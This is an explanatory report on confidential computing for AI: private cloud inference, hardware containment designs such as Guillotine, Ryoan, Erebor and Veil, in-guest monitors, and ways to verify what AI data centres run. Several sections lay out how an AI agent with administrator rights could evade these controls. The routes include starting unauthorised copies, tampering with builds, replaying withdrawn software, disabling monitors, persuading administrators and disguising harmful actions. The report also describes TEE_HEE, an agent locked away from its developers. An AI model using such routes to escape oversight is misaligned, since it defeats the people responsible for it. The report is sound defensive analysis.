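Cloudflare maintains WhatsApp's log and signs and numbers each entry, and the app checks the signature. The log has no Merkle tree, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to sign a program for Meta and leave it out of the log that researchers see. Meta also logs hashes of its models and system prompts, so outsiders can tell when either changes but cannot read the contents.

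### Preventing the operator from singling out a user

An attacker who controls a few servers might try to route one journalist's requests to those servers. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) highlights Apple's "non-targetability" rule, which says that a limited compromise must not allow this.

The defence is to choose a server without knowing who sent the request. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes Apple's version step by step. A device first obtains a long-lived token, exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens, and uses one with each request. The request goes through a relay run by another company, which can read the user's internet address but not the request. Apple's gateway can check the one-time token but does not receive the address.

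This prevents targeting but not random exposure. Suppose an attacker controls k of N servers and each request goes to one at random. The chance that at least one of a user's r requests reaches a compromised server is

1 − (1 − k/N)^r

If 10 of 10,000 servers are compromised, the chance of reaching at least one of them is 0.1% with one request and about 63% with a thousand. The attacker would then have the text of a request but not the sender's address, although the text might identify the sender.

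Some WhatsApp features are an exception because they use the relay only while selecting a server and then connect directly, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta. Meta says it preserves non-targetability in those cases through random selection, strict limits on retries and a minimum number of servers to choose from.

### What still leaves the protected servers

Operators need some information to keep a service running. WhatsApp's operators cannot log in to a guest, but they receive counters, figures such as GPU temperature and power use, and log lines that match an approved list. The filters are part of the measured software, so Meta cannot change them without changing the hash.

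Web search can expose more. When a WhatsApp prompt requires current information, the model writes a search query, and the guest sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, but 500 characters is still enough for a name and a medical condition. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can see them or turn search off.

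### What was running by late 2026

Apple has run Private Cloud Compute on its own chips since 2024. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that researchers can run the service's software on a Mac, modify it and check the log for consistency. The Google Cloud version entered a preview in summer 2026. Apple said the full protections would arrive gradually during the preview, and promised to publish the programs and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

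Google uses Private AI Compute for suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and for summaries in its Recorder app, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*. WhatsApp uses Private Processing for message summaries and writing help. In May 2026, Meta announced a mode for private chats with its AI. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026) describes it as rolling out over the following months.

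The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design is a proposal from June 2025. It does not show whether Anthropic or OpenAI was running such a service in late 2026.

### If the administrator is an AI agent

Pattern Labs and Anthropic plan for an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE. An AI agent with administrator rights on the host machines has no more control than that attacker, so if the hardware works, it can see the weights and prompts only in encrypted form. What else the agent can do depends on its rights beyond those machines.

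It can always stop the service, which Meta names as the main attack that SEV-SNP leaves open to a malicious hypervisor.

The agent may also be able to use a model whose weights it cannot read. A key server checks which software a guest runs but not why somebody started it, so if the server releases the key to any guest with an approved hash, the agent can start an extra copy of the service and send it its own prompts. It could also collect the answers to train an imitation. Keeping the key server offline by default helps, and limiting the number of guests that can hold the key would too.

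The agent could not rewrite real users' encrypted prompts, but if it controlled the ordinary servers that handle WhatsApp's web searches, it could return false pages containing instructions for the model. Meta set its limit of five queries partly to guard against such attacks.

Access to the build and release systems would be more dangerous. An agent that slipped a change into the guest's code could get the company to approve and log the new hash, and the altered guest would then pass attestation everywhere. Meta requires several people to review changes and tracks where each program came from. Its log would record the bad version but not block it. Meta may also withhold some program files while suppliers fix a flaw, typically for up to 90 days. Researchers might therefore find the change long after the agent had read users' messages.

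An agent without access to those systems could try an old version of the guest with a known flaw. Meta publishes a signed list of withdrawn software every three hours, but each list is valid for 24 hours. A hostile host could presumably keep using a withdrawn version for up to a day by presenting the list issued before the withdrawal.

Apple's approach on Google Cloud addresses an earlier step, gaining privileged access to the host. If the host software provides no such access, as Apple intends, the agent has no administrator account to take over and would first need to find a flaw in the host.

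## Designs for keeping an AI system inside a hardware boundary

Containing an AI system means limiting what it can reach and change while people study or use it. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) surveyed the tools then available and concluded that none had been developed with an AI adversary in mind. Every major virtualization and sandboxing product they checked had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years.

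They recommended combining different kinds of tools, such as a virtual machine and a restricted programming language, so that a single flaw would not let the AI escape. They considered an air gap (physical disconnection from the internet) insufficient because a disconnected AI could still falsify its own tests, disable its monitors or hide a copy of itself in the hardware.

Babcock and colleagues singled out GPU drivers as a risk because a driver needs low-level access to the hardware and exposes a large, complicated interface to attack. They were unsure how to fix this, but suggested checking and restricting the commands programs send to the GPU.

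They also expected researchers to reject any containment that slowed them down too much. Light containment, such as virtual machines and firewalls, is cheap enough for everyday use but probably would not hold a superintelligent system. Heavy containment is supposed to hold one, for example by limiting its output to a few yes-or-no answers, but a competitive laboratory would not accept the cost. Their middle category covers measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude, including specialized hardware.

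Companies now sell sandboxes for running code that AI systems write. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) tested five of them with 28 probes for information about the host. Three of the products give each guest its own small virtual machine. Two of these leaked nothing, and the third leaked one item. The gVisor sandbox, which imitates an operating system in software, leaked two, and Daytona, whose guests share the host's operating system kernel, leaked ten. Babcock and colleagues wanted to keep details of the containment from the AI because such details could help it plan an escape, though leaking them is not itself an escape.

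### Guillotine's two kinds of core

Guillotine, the containment design by Mickens and colleagues, requires new processors. On an ordinary processor, the hypervisor (the control software) and its guests share cores, the units that carry out instructions, and can therefore leak information to each other. A Guillotine machine would have model cores, which run only the model's software, and hypervisor cores, which run only the hypervisor. Each kind would have its own memory and caches, and no wiring would connect a model core to the hypervisor's memory.

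The hypervisor cores would be wired so that they could pause a model core, read or change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. They could also wipe the core's caches and other internal state, where a model might otherwise store information for later use.

Processors mark each page of memory as executable or non-executable and run instructions only from executable pages. In Guillotine, a design by Mickens and colleagues, a hypervisor core locks these marks so that the model's software cannot create a new executable page or write to an existing one. This is meant to stop a model from adding code to improve itself.

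Under this rule, a model could still run new programs if the boundary contains an interpreter, such as Python's, because an interpreter reads programs as ordinary data and needs no new executable pages to run them. Mickens and colleagues also propose stopping model cores from reading or changing the pages that hold the weights. This protection probably matters more for a language model, since most of its abilities are in its weights.

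Before loading a model, the administrators' control console uses attestation to check that the machine has genuine Guillotine chips and an approved hypervisor. Attestation does not detect extra hardware, which a model might persuade a technician to plug in, so people also have to inspect the machine.

### Six levels and seven administrators

Guillotine has six isolation levels.

| Level | Effect |
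|---|---|
| Standard | The model can use every input and output it has been granted |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or logs more |
| Severed | The model has no inputs or outputs, but its cores stay on for inspection |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so people must replace them before a restart |
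| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other physical means destroy the machine |

The hypervisor can move to a stricter isolation level by itself, but not to a looser one. Seven administrators control the console, and any three of them can tighten the isolation, while relaxing it takes five. The hypervisor cores and the console exchange regular signals, and the machine goes offline if either side stops receiving them.

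These thresholds protect equally against two kinds of manipulation. A model would have to persuade five administrators to get a restriction lifted, and also five to block a new one, because any three it had not persuaded could impose it. The drawback is that three corrupted or mistaken administrators can shut the system down.

If a model had an independent one-in-ten chance of persuading each administrator, it would persuade at least five about 0.02% of the time. But their decisions would not be independent, because they would probably read the same outputs and talk to one another. An argument that persuaded one could persuade the rest.

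### One network request

Suppose a model running at the standard level needs a record from an outside database.

1. The model's software writes its request into a region of memory that the model cores and hypervisor cores share. The address belongs to a port, which is a permission to use one particular device, in this case a network card.
2. The write interrupts a hypervisor core. The hardware limits the rate of these interrupts so that the model cannot overwhelm the core.
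3. The hypervisor core examines the request and can log it. A misbehavior detector can look at the request and at the model's internal state.
4. If the request passes, the hypervisor core connects to the database over TLS. Its certificate, signed by an AI regulator, identifies it as a Guillotine machine, which warns the database's operator that a potentially dangerous model is on the other end. Two Guillotine machines refuse to connect to each other, so their models cannot work together on improving themselves.
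5. The hypervisor core receives the reply and can remove suspicious text. It then puts the reply in the shared memory and interrupts the model core.

If the detector objects, it raises an alarm at the control console, which can close the port or cut off all of them.

Ordinary virtual machines can often use a device directly for speed. Guillotine forbids the model from doing this with devices such as the network card, so that every request passes through the hypervisor. Chip makers, however, are developing standards such as TDISP, which gives a GPU direct access to a guest's private memory.

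### What Guillotine leaves open

Mickens and colleagues presented Guillotine at a 2025 workshop on operating systems, without a prototype or any measurements. Guillotine would require newly designed chips and a mathematical proof that its hypervisor software is correct. Researchers have produced such proofs for small systems, but the work is slow.

Guillotine also sends GPU commands through ports, which could slow generation. In Asad and Grunseid's test of a 9-billion-parameter model, the processor sent the GPU about 185 commands for each step of generation, and a step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection. If Guillotine's checks added 10 microseconds to each command, a step would take 41% longer. If they added 100 microseconds, it would take about five times as long.

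Recording many commands and starting them together would reduce the number of checks, but the hypervisor would have to check a long sequence at once. A single command may also reveal little, because it mostly names a calculation and the memory to use, while the model's intermediate results are in the GPU's memory. GPUs that share a large model also exchange data directly, and Mickens and colleagues do not explain how a hypervisor core would mediate that traffic.

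The paper treats the misbehavior detector as a black box, although the detector is part of the trusted computing base. Mickens and colleagues suggest several existing techniques for the detector. One alters the model's internal activity to make a dangerous answer less harmful, and another stops an answer when that activity enters a problematic region. Others filter prompts or replies. Guillotine would give any of these reliable access to the model and a way to enforce the detector's decisions, but it would not make the detector better at recognizing deception.

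A model can also cause harm through outputs it is allowed to produce, such as subtly flawed code or text that persuades a user to do something dangerous. Babcock and colleagues worried about messages hidden in images and in the pattern of a machine's power use. These are versions of Lampson's confinement problem, and separate cores do not solve it, because people have to read the model's answers for it to be useful.

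Administrators can also open the wrong port. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that agents had reached outside systems, in part because of misconfigured tests. Attestation could catch that kind of error only if the measurement covered the port settings and someone had specified the correct settings.

### Ryoan

Guillotine requires a host that the AI's owner trusts. Two-way isolation is meant for rented machines, where the owner may not trust the host. It keeps the host out of the guest and stops the program inside the guest from leaking the data it holds.

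*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) is an early design that combines two existing tools. An SGX enclave keeps the host from reading the program's memory. Inside the enclave, Google's Native Client checks the program's machine code before running it and confines the program to its own memory. The user verifies through attestation that the enclave contains Ryoan, and Ryoan checks the program's signature, so the user does not have to see the program's code, which may be a trade secret.

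In one example from the Ryoan paper, Alice sends health data to 23andMe, which uses a machine-learning service from Amazon. Ryoan runs each company's program in its own enclave and labels the data to show whose secrets it contains. A program that has read Alice's data can no longer write to disk or call the operating system. It works with temporary files in memory and passes its result along a route that Alice has approved. Ryoan removes her label only when it returns the final answer to her.

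The size of an answer could carry information, so a formula based on the input's size fixes the size of each program's output in advance. Ryoan pads short outputs and cuts off long ones. After each request, it deletes or resets the program so that none of Alice's data remains for the next customer.

The program can still leak information by choosing when to finish. Ryoan can limit this by allowing only certain durations. With n possible durations, one request leaks at most

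log₂ n bits

With eight possible durations, each request can therefore leak up to three bits. If the program has no source of randomness, sending the same input again leaks the same three bits. With randomness, the program can leak a different part of the input each time, and someone who watches enough repeats can recover all of it. A single fixed duration would close the channel, but every request would have to take as long as the slowest one. Hunt and colleagues left this option to future work.

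These rules would be awkward for a chatbot. Ryoan would have to pad every reply to the maximum length, and the user's device would have to resend the conversation with each new message because the program keeps no memory. Language models also usually choose words partly at random, which makes repeated requests risky.

Ryoan does not block leaks through the hardware. A malicious program could send signals through the caches it uses or the pages it touches, both of which the host could watch. Hunt and colleagues also list the memory addresses visible on the bus and the processor's performance counters as possible channels. They wanted the prototype to show chip makers why these leaks needed fixing.

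### Erebor

Erebor, by Zhang and colleagues, moves two-way isolation into a confidential virtual machine. Its monitor separates the client's data from everything else in the guest, including the operating system, which the service's developer controls.

A client's encrypted connection ends at the monitor, which places the client's data in a sandbox. The monitor controls the guest's page tables, so the operating system cannot read the sandbox's memory or turn it into shared memory that the host can read. The monitor also hides the contents of the processor's registers whenever the sandbox is interrupted.

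The sandboxed program cannot call the operating system or the hypervisor. A library inside the sandbox supplies files, memory and other basic services instead. The monitor returns the result to the client.

Some earlier systems used AMD's privilege levels inside the guest to protect such a monitor. Cloud providers sometimes reserve those levels for their own software, and using them requires changes to the hypervisor. Erebor instead uses ordinary Intel features to divide the guest's kernel into two modes. One feature tags each page of kernel memory with a number from 0 to 15 and uses the tags to control which pages the running code may read or write. Another restricts where the kernel can jump, which helps keep it from entering the monitor at an unintended point. A customer can install Erebor without the provider's help.

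Erebor slowed programs by 4.5% to 13.2% in tests that included image processing, intrusion detection and language model inference. Letting clients share large read-only data cut memory overhead by up to 89.1% compared with simpler designs. For a language model, the weights are the obvious data to share.

These figures are encouraging, but the tests ran everything on the CPU. A GPU in the guest would need its own protected connection, and the monitor would have to control what the GPU could read and where it could send data. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of training and fine-tuning models with a large, fast-changing software stack that the data's owner cannot trust. Its design also restricts the untrusted software's input and output.

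Zhang and colleagues assume that the service's developer wants to collect data but returns correct answers. They argue that clients can compare several providers and that wrong answers would hurt the developer's reputation. The assumption is reasonable for a company selling image processing, but a model that is itself the adversary might give false or manipulative answers, and Erebor would deliver them to the user.

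### Veil

A monitor can also record what happens inside a guest. An attacker who takes over an ordinary operating system can delete its logs, and so could an AI agent with administrator rights. *Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) protects the logs with AMD's privilege levels. Veil's monitor runs at level 0, its logging service at level 1, and the guest's ordinary operating system at level 3. The operating system can add log entries but cannot read, change or delete them.

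The timing of each entry is important. If the guest is about to load a new driver, for example, the following happens:

1. The operating system's audit software creates a log entry and writes it to a small area of shared memory.
2. The operating system asks the hypervisor to switch to the logging service.
3. The logging service copies the entry into its protected memory.
4. The hypervisor switches back, and only then does the operating system load the driver.

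The log therefore contains the event even if the driver lets an attacker take over the guest a moment later. The attacker can then omit or invent later events but can't erase earlier entries. The guest's owner retrieves the entries over an encrypted connection to the monitor.

The protected memory can fill up. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that a typical machine produces about 1 gigabyte of logs a day, so an owner with 1 gigabyte of storage should collect them daily. An AI agent that generated events a thousand times faster would fill that space in less than 90 seconds. A deployment would need an alarm for this, and probably a rule that pauses the guest when the log is full.

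Veil can also protect the kernel's code. It makes the code pages read-only and stops the kernel from executing its data pages, much like Guillotine's ban on new executable pages. Before the kernel loads a driver, Veil copies it into protected memory and checks its signature there, so an attacker cannot replace the driver after the check.

Ahmad and colleagues found no noticeable slowdown when programs did not use Veil's services. Programs that used them slowed by 2% to 64%, although the paper's introduction gives a maximum of 18%. These ranges cover several services, including protected enclaves, so they do not isolate the slowdown from logging. Veil added less than two seconds to the guest's startup time. Its monitor and services have about 4,100 lines of code, compared with more than 31 million in Linux, which makes a thorough review much more realistic.

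Unlike Erebor, Veil needs changes to the hypervisor, which carries out every switch between privilege levels. Like SGX enclaves, Veil's enclaves protect the program inside from outside software but do not confine that program.

| Design | Can the host read the program's memory? | How it restricts the program | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillotine | Yes, deliberately | Hypervisor cores check every request to a device | Messages or harm in permitted outputs |
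| Ryoan | No | One output of a preset size per request | Execution time and hardware leaks |
| Erebor | No | No system calls; the monitor handles all data | Timing and hardware leaks |
| Veil | No | Protects logs and kernel code, but does not block network use | Leaks by programs, and false log entries after a takeover |

### An agent that held its own passwords

Hardware that hides a guest from a dishonest cloud provider can also hide an AI system from the people responsible for it. In 2024, the AI company Nous Research and members of Flashbots, an organization that works on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, deliberately hid an AI system in this way. Their code repository dates to October 29 of that year, according to Ecosyste.ms (2024), a directory of open-source software.

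Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how the developers of an AI agent called TEE_HEE gave it sole control of an X (formerly Twitter) account and an Ethereum wallet, because they wanted to prove that no person was secretly writing its posts. They ran the agent's software in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX and gave it the passwords to an email account and the X account. The software replaced both passwords with ones it generated inside the virtual machine, and removed the phone number, connected apps and open sessions from the X account. The email account had no recovery option, so the developers could not reset its password.

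The guest then requested an attestation report with the account's name in the report data. Anyone could compare the hash in the report with the published code and confirm that this software had taken over the account. The guest had no administrator login. It posted every 30 minutes, and for the first week the developers could not post in its name or delete its posts.

People still had considerable control over TEE_HEE, which Flashbots' *The MEV Letter* called "fully autonomous". The developers could turn off the only machine it ran on, and the software was programmed to print the passwords to a debugging log after seven days. The language model ran outside the TEE, and the guest reached it through OpenRouter. Nous Research acknowledged that they had to trust OpenRouter to handle those requests faithfully. A dishonest model provider could have chosen every post without changing the attestation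 report.

The experiment shows that a TEE can lock people out of accounts they set up. A more capable agent could hold cloud accounts or large sums of money this way, without the seven-day release. Cutting the power would stop the agent only if there were no other copies and someone could identify the machine it was running on. The host could not identify it by searching its guests' memory.

### Putting the monitor inside

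An overseer who cannot look into the guest from the host can require a monitor inside the guest. Security companies face the same problem with ordinary malware. *Secure and Efficient Monitoring of Confidential VMs Using Programmable Read-ahead with eBPF* (Uesugi and Kourai, 2026) describes how earlier researchers kept intrusion detectors working by installing small programs in the guest to supply the data. The detector has to contact these programs each time it needs data, so Uesugi and Kourai worked on fetching it ahead of time.

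An AI agent with administrator rights could disable a monitor that shares its operating system, so designs such as Veil and Erebor give the monitor more privilege than the operating system. This also keeps the monitor out of the memory that the AI can read. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues proposed tripwires that shut an AI down when it behaves suspiciously, and wanted them kept out of that memory so that the AI could not study them.

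*Confining Untrusted Programs within Confidential VMs* (2024) describes a design that gives the guest's owner more control over the monitor by letting them write the monitoring rules. The design runs untrusted programs in a restricted part of an AMD guest and filters their system calls. Sending system calls through the monitor made them several times slower. A program that mostly calculates would slow down very little, but an agent that constantly opens files and starts other programs could slow down a lot.

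The overseer also needs proof that the monitor is there. The measured startup software can include the monitor, and AMD's attestation report includes the privilege level of the software that requested it. A report requested from privilege level 0, with the expected hash of the startup software, shows that the monitor started in control of the guest. A key server can require this report before releasing the key to the model's weights. This does not help if the operator or the AI already has an unencrypted copy of the weights and can start a guest without a monitor.

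Monitoring also weakens the boundary slightly, because a monitor that can read every prompt and send out detailed logs could expose users' private conversations to the overseer. To limit this, the monitor could report only whether a conversation looks dangerous. If the timing of reports is fixed, this reveals at most one bit per conversation, but it gives the overseer very little to investigate. A sealed log inside the guest could hold the details until several people agreed to open it.

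System calls show which files an agent opened and which servers it contacted, but not why it did so. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity needs access to the GPU's results, and Verma and Drean found that one such tool made confidential inference considerably slower. An overseer on a tight budget will probably start with system calls and network traffic, where a patient agent can make harmful actions look like ordinary work.

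## Designs for letting outsiders check what an AI data center runs

A regulator, a customer, or a foreign government that has agreed to limits on AI may require an AI company to show which models its data center runs and whether the safety filters are on. Remote attestation could let the company do this without handing over its weights or its users' prompts, because a signed report contains hashes and settings instead of the data itself.

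Gloria Z worked through this idea in June 2026 for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. It starts from nuclear agreements, under which states declare their facilities and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI companies would declare their workloads. For example, a company might declare that a certain server ran a certain model on a certain input at a certain time and produced a certain output. The declaration would contain hashes in place of the private data.

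### Accurate, compliant and complete

A declaration is accurate if it describes what actually ran, and compliant if what ran followed the rules. The declarations are complete if together they cover everything that ran.

A TEE helps with accuracy. The inference server can hash the weights as it loads them and log the computation each request used. The attestation report identifies the server's software, so a checker who has reviewed that software has good reason to believe its log. But if the server hashes the weights too early during loading, or leaves the order of the numbers unspecified, two quite different models could have the same hash.

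A TEE also helps with compliance because developers can write rules into the measured software. The server can pass every prompt through a safety filter before it reaches the model, and add a summary of its work to a public log at regular intervals. Gloria Z suggests sending flagged prompts to another protected system, which would decide how to handle them under its own privacy rules. An outside identity service could confirm a user's age without letting the company or the auditor connect a name to a conversation. Rules could also cover how developers made the model. Bursell describes a chain of attestations from the data sets through training to the model that answers users.

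Completeness is much harder, because a report covers only one guest.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for testing a model's accuracy and compliance. Often the model's owner will not give the auditor the weights, and the auditor will not give the owner the test questions, because the owner could train the model on them. The prototype lets each party encrypt its secret and send it to a TEE that both have checked.

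1. The owner sends the model to a TEE, which compresses it and signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. This step is optional.
2. The owner loads the compressed model into a fresh TEE, and the auditor loads the tests. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox and releases a single overall result. It publishes a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the tests.
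3. Another TEE serves the model to users and shuts down if the model's hash does not match the published one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. A user who receives a harmful answer could show that statement to a regulator.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in an AWS Nitro Enclave, with the weights compressed to 4 bits each. The enclave had no GPU, so the model ran on the CPU. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions; XSum, which tests summarizing; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies.

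| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost per token, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine for the same four working cores. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio matches the four-core machine without an enclave. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

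Most of that gap comes from using a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. That estimate now looks pessimistic, since the 2026 confidential GPU benchmarks described earlier all showed throughput losses of less than half.

The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version, which also ran with different context settings. The design lets an owner audit the compressed model and then deploy the full one, so a test for dangerous abilities could miss something that only the full model can do.

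A signed score is only as informative as the test. Developers can train a model to deliberately underperform on a hazardous task, and the TEE would sign the low score like any other. Everyone involved must also trust Amazon, which supplies the Nitro hardware and runs the data center.

### One percent of the GPUs

Suppose a company declares that its data center of 10,000 GPUs runs only approved models. This is true of 9,900 of them, and every guest virtual machine on those GPUs returns a fresh, valid report with an approved hash. The host assigns the other 100 GPUs to a virtual machine that is training a forbidden model. The monitored guests cannot detect that machine because the hardware isolates guests from one another.

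Gloria Z assumes that each GPU performs 10^15 operations a second and takes 10^24 operations as the limit, which is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by MIRI. The hidden GPUs would reach it in

10^24 / (100 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds

or about 116 days, which the post rounds to 100. If the GPUs averaged only 40% of that speed, the run would take 289 days.

| Share of GPUs hidden | Number hidden | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
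|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 100 | 116 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 11.6 days |
| 100% | 10,000 | 28 hours |

To be confident that a hidden run would take at least two years, a checker would have to account for all but about 15 of the GPUs.

The checker could list every GPU in the building and demand frequent reports from each one, which would help because each GPU has its own key. But the host could use a GPU for something else between reports. The list would also have to be complete, so someone would have to count the chips and look for GPUs in other buildings.

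*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify AI agreements, treats secret facilities as detectable once they hold the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. That figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a secret site of that size could pass MIRI's threshold in just over a day. Detection at that scale would be more useful against a run of 10^27 operations, which would take the same site over three years.

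### Measuring power

A GPU draws current in a different pattern when training a model than when answering prompts. A checker can measure the current from outside the chip, without trusting the chip's software or its maker.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200. He recorded the declared work (reading prompts, generating answers and idling) and fitted a detector that flags anything unlike those recordings, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. In a day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

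At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but a checker would need a way to sort through alarms before sending inspectors. The test model also had only 168 million parameters and ran on one GPU.

The recordings of declared work are a weak point, because the checker makes them on the company's own hardware. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second stretches of declared work. When he added 18 stretches of training to those recordings, the detector missed every part of a run in which training and inference shared the GPU. It raised no extra alarms that might have warned the checker, and it still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so it would have seemed to work in a simple test.

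Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to fool the detector. The results he reports for earlier detectors, which learned from examples of training, give some reason for caution. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector identified training with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari's did so with 98% accuracy, but its detection rate fell to 43% for one disguise that was not among its examples.

### Recording traffic and repeating the work

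A company gains little from a hidden training run if it cannot get the results out of the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between the data center and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the checker, while the company would store the data.

The checker could later pick records at random. The company would have to supply the matching data to a separate, protected facility, which would run the same job again and compare the results. If a fraction p of the records are false, k random checks will find at least one of them with probability

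1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. The number of checks needed does not grow with traffic, so this method could work for a very large data center.

The gateway would also scramble unused fields in the network messages and even out their timing, because a company could hide information in either. A passive splitter on the outgoing fiber would let the company confirm that the checker receives only hashes. Neither side would have to trust a processor the other supplied, which would avoid much of the argument over who made the chips.

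Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification, and they estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their design does not prevent a hidden run, and it depends on people watching the building, because otherwise an employee could walk out with the weights on a disk.

Recomputation, which means running a job again, can expose a company that declares work it never did to explain what its GPUs were doing. But a GPU does not always produce exactly the same output twice, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and a company could hide information in those differences. According to Gloria Z, researchers have tested TEE-based protocols on a small model running on a CPU, but the methods still need testing with the largest models and in production.

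### Challenging the memory

A checker can also test what is in a GPU's memory. It sends the GPU some data and later asks for a quick calculation that uses it. The answer comes back quickly if the data is still in the GPU's own memory, and late if the data has moved to the CPU's memory. The same method can test whether the declared model is loaded, or fill the spare memory so that an undeclared model has no room.

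*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports tests on an H100 that was also running language models. Qwen2.5-72B was too big for the GPU's memory and forced out part of the challenge data, which visibly slowed the reply. Smaller models caused less delay. To catch a small hidden model, a checker would presumably have to fill nearly all the free memory, which a working server may need for its users' conversations.

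Gloria Z argues for combining checks of power, traffic, memory and recomputed jobs, because a cheating operator would have to give a false account that is consistent with all of them. The GPU's performance counters would be a useful addition, but NVIDIA's confidential mode turns them off.

Ordinary inspections need no new technology. Inspectors could count GPUs, look for unlisted cables and check that nobody has moved the power probes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

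### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne (2025) observe in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a TEE makes it harder to falsify a record of what ran, but does not stop a developer from running other software without recording it. They want to build a restriction on what can run into the AI chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the overall proposal, known as FlexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a series of reports for the British research agency ARIA.

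Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small guarantee processor. In the strongest version, all data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way to the AI chip. It could sign statements about the work, such as the total computation used to train a model, without revealing the details. It could also block work that broke a rule. Its design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it.

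Sensors in the enclosure would detect an attempt to open it and would then erase the chip's secret keys. They could also disable the chip permanently, for example by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

The rules would be software, so the parties could change them. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the named parties had signed it, for example five of seven states. It would also stop the AI chip unless the operator installed updates regularly, perhaps every three months. Guillotine has a regulator certify each machine, whereas FlexHEG could divide that authority among several governments.

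A three-month interval would let an operator ignore a new rule for up to three months, while a much shorter one would burden honest operators. States might also want a minimum set of permitted uses that no later vote could take away. But if someone found a security flaw in that permanent part, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation.

### Counting operations across many chips

Enforcing a limit on training requires counting the operations of every chip that contributed to a model. Petrie and Aarne describe how guarantee processors could keep this count. Each processor counts its own chip's operations and attaches its log to any data it sends. The receiving processor records the highest count it has received for each chip.

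Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. With a single running total, A would have added B's figure of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and reported 5,000. A log covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

A company could try to reset the operation count by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding unexplained data for a few months before it can enter. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, training a model with 10^27 operations would take around 30 months.

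This would largely close the completeness gap for chips that have the hardware, because a hidden virtual machine on one of them would face the same rules. It would not affect chips that lack the hardware, and a state that can make chips could go back to producing ordinary ones. A guarantee processor also cannot detect a user's intent. If a model searches software for security flaws, the computation looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

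FlexHEG is also far from deployment. Petrie and Aarne wanted it in data centers by 2027. But they estimated that once a chip maker began serious development, chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work. Adapting the network cards in existing servers might take two to four years. They also believe states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

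### Commercial demand and a hostile state

Gloria Z argues for starting with existing TEEs mainly on economic grounds. Companies such as Apple and Meta already use them to market their services as private, and a user's app makes almost the same checks that an auditor would. The companies therefore have their own reasons to fix security flaws and make their software easier to inspect. They would have much less to do under a treaty that built on this work than under one that required a new kind of chip.

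Petrie and colleagues imagine a similar path for FlexHEG. US export controls and customers who want to protect their models would create demand for secure hardware. Governments would then require it in some data centers, and states could later agree to adopt it more widely.

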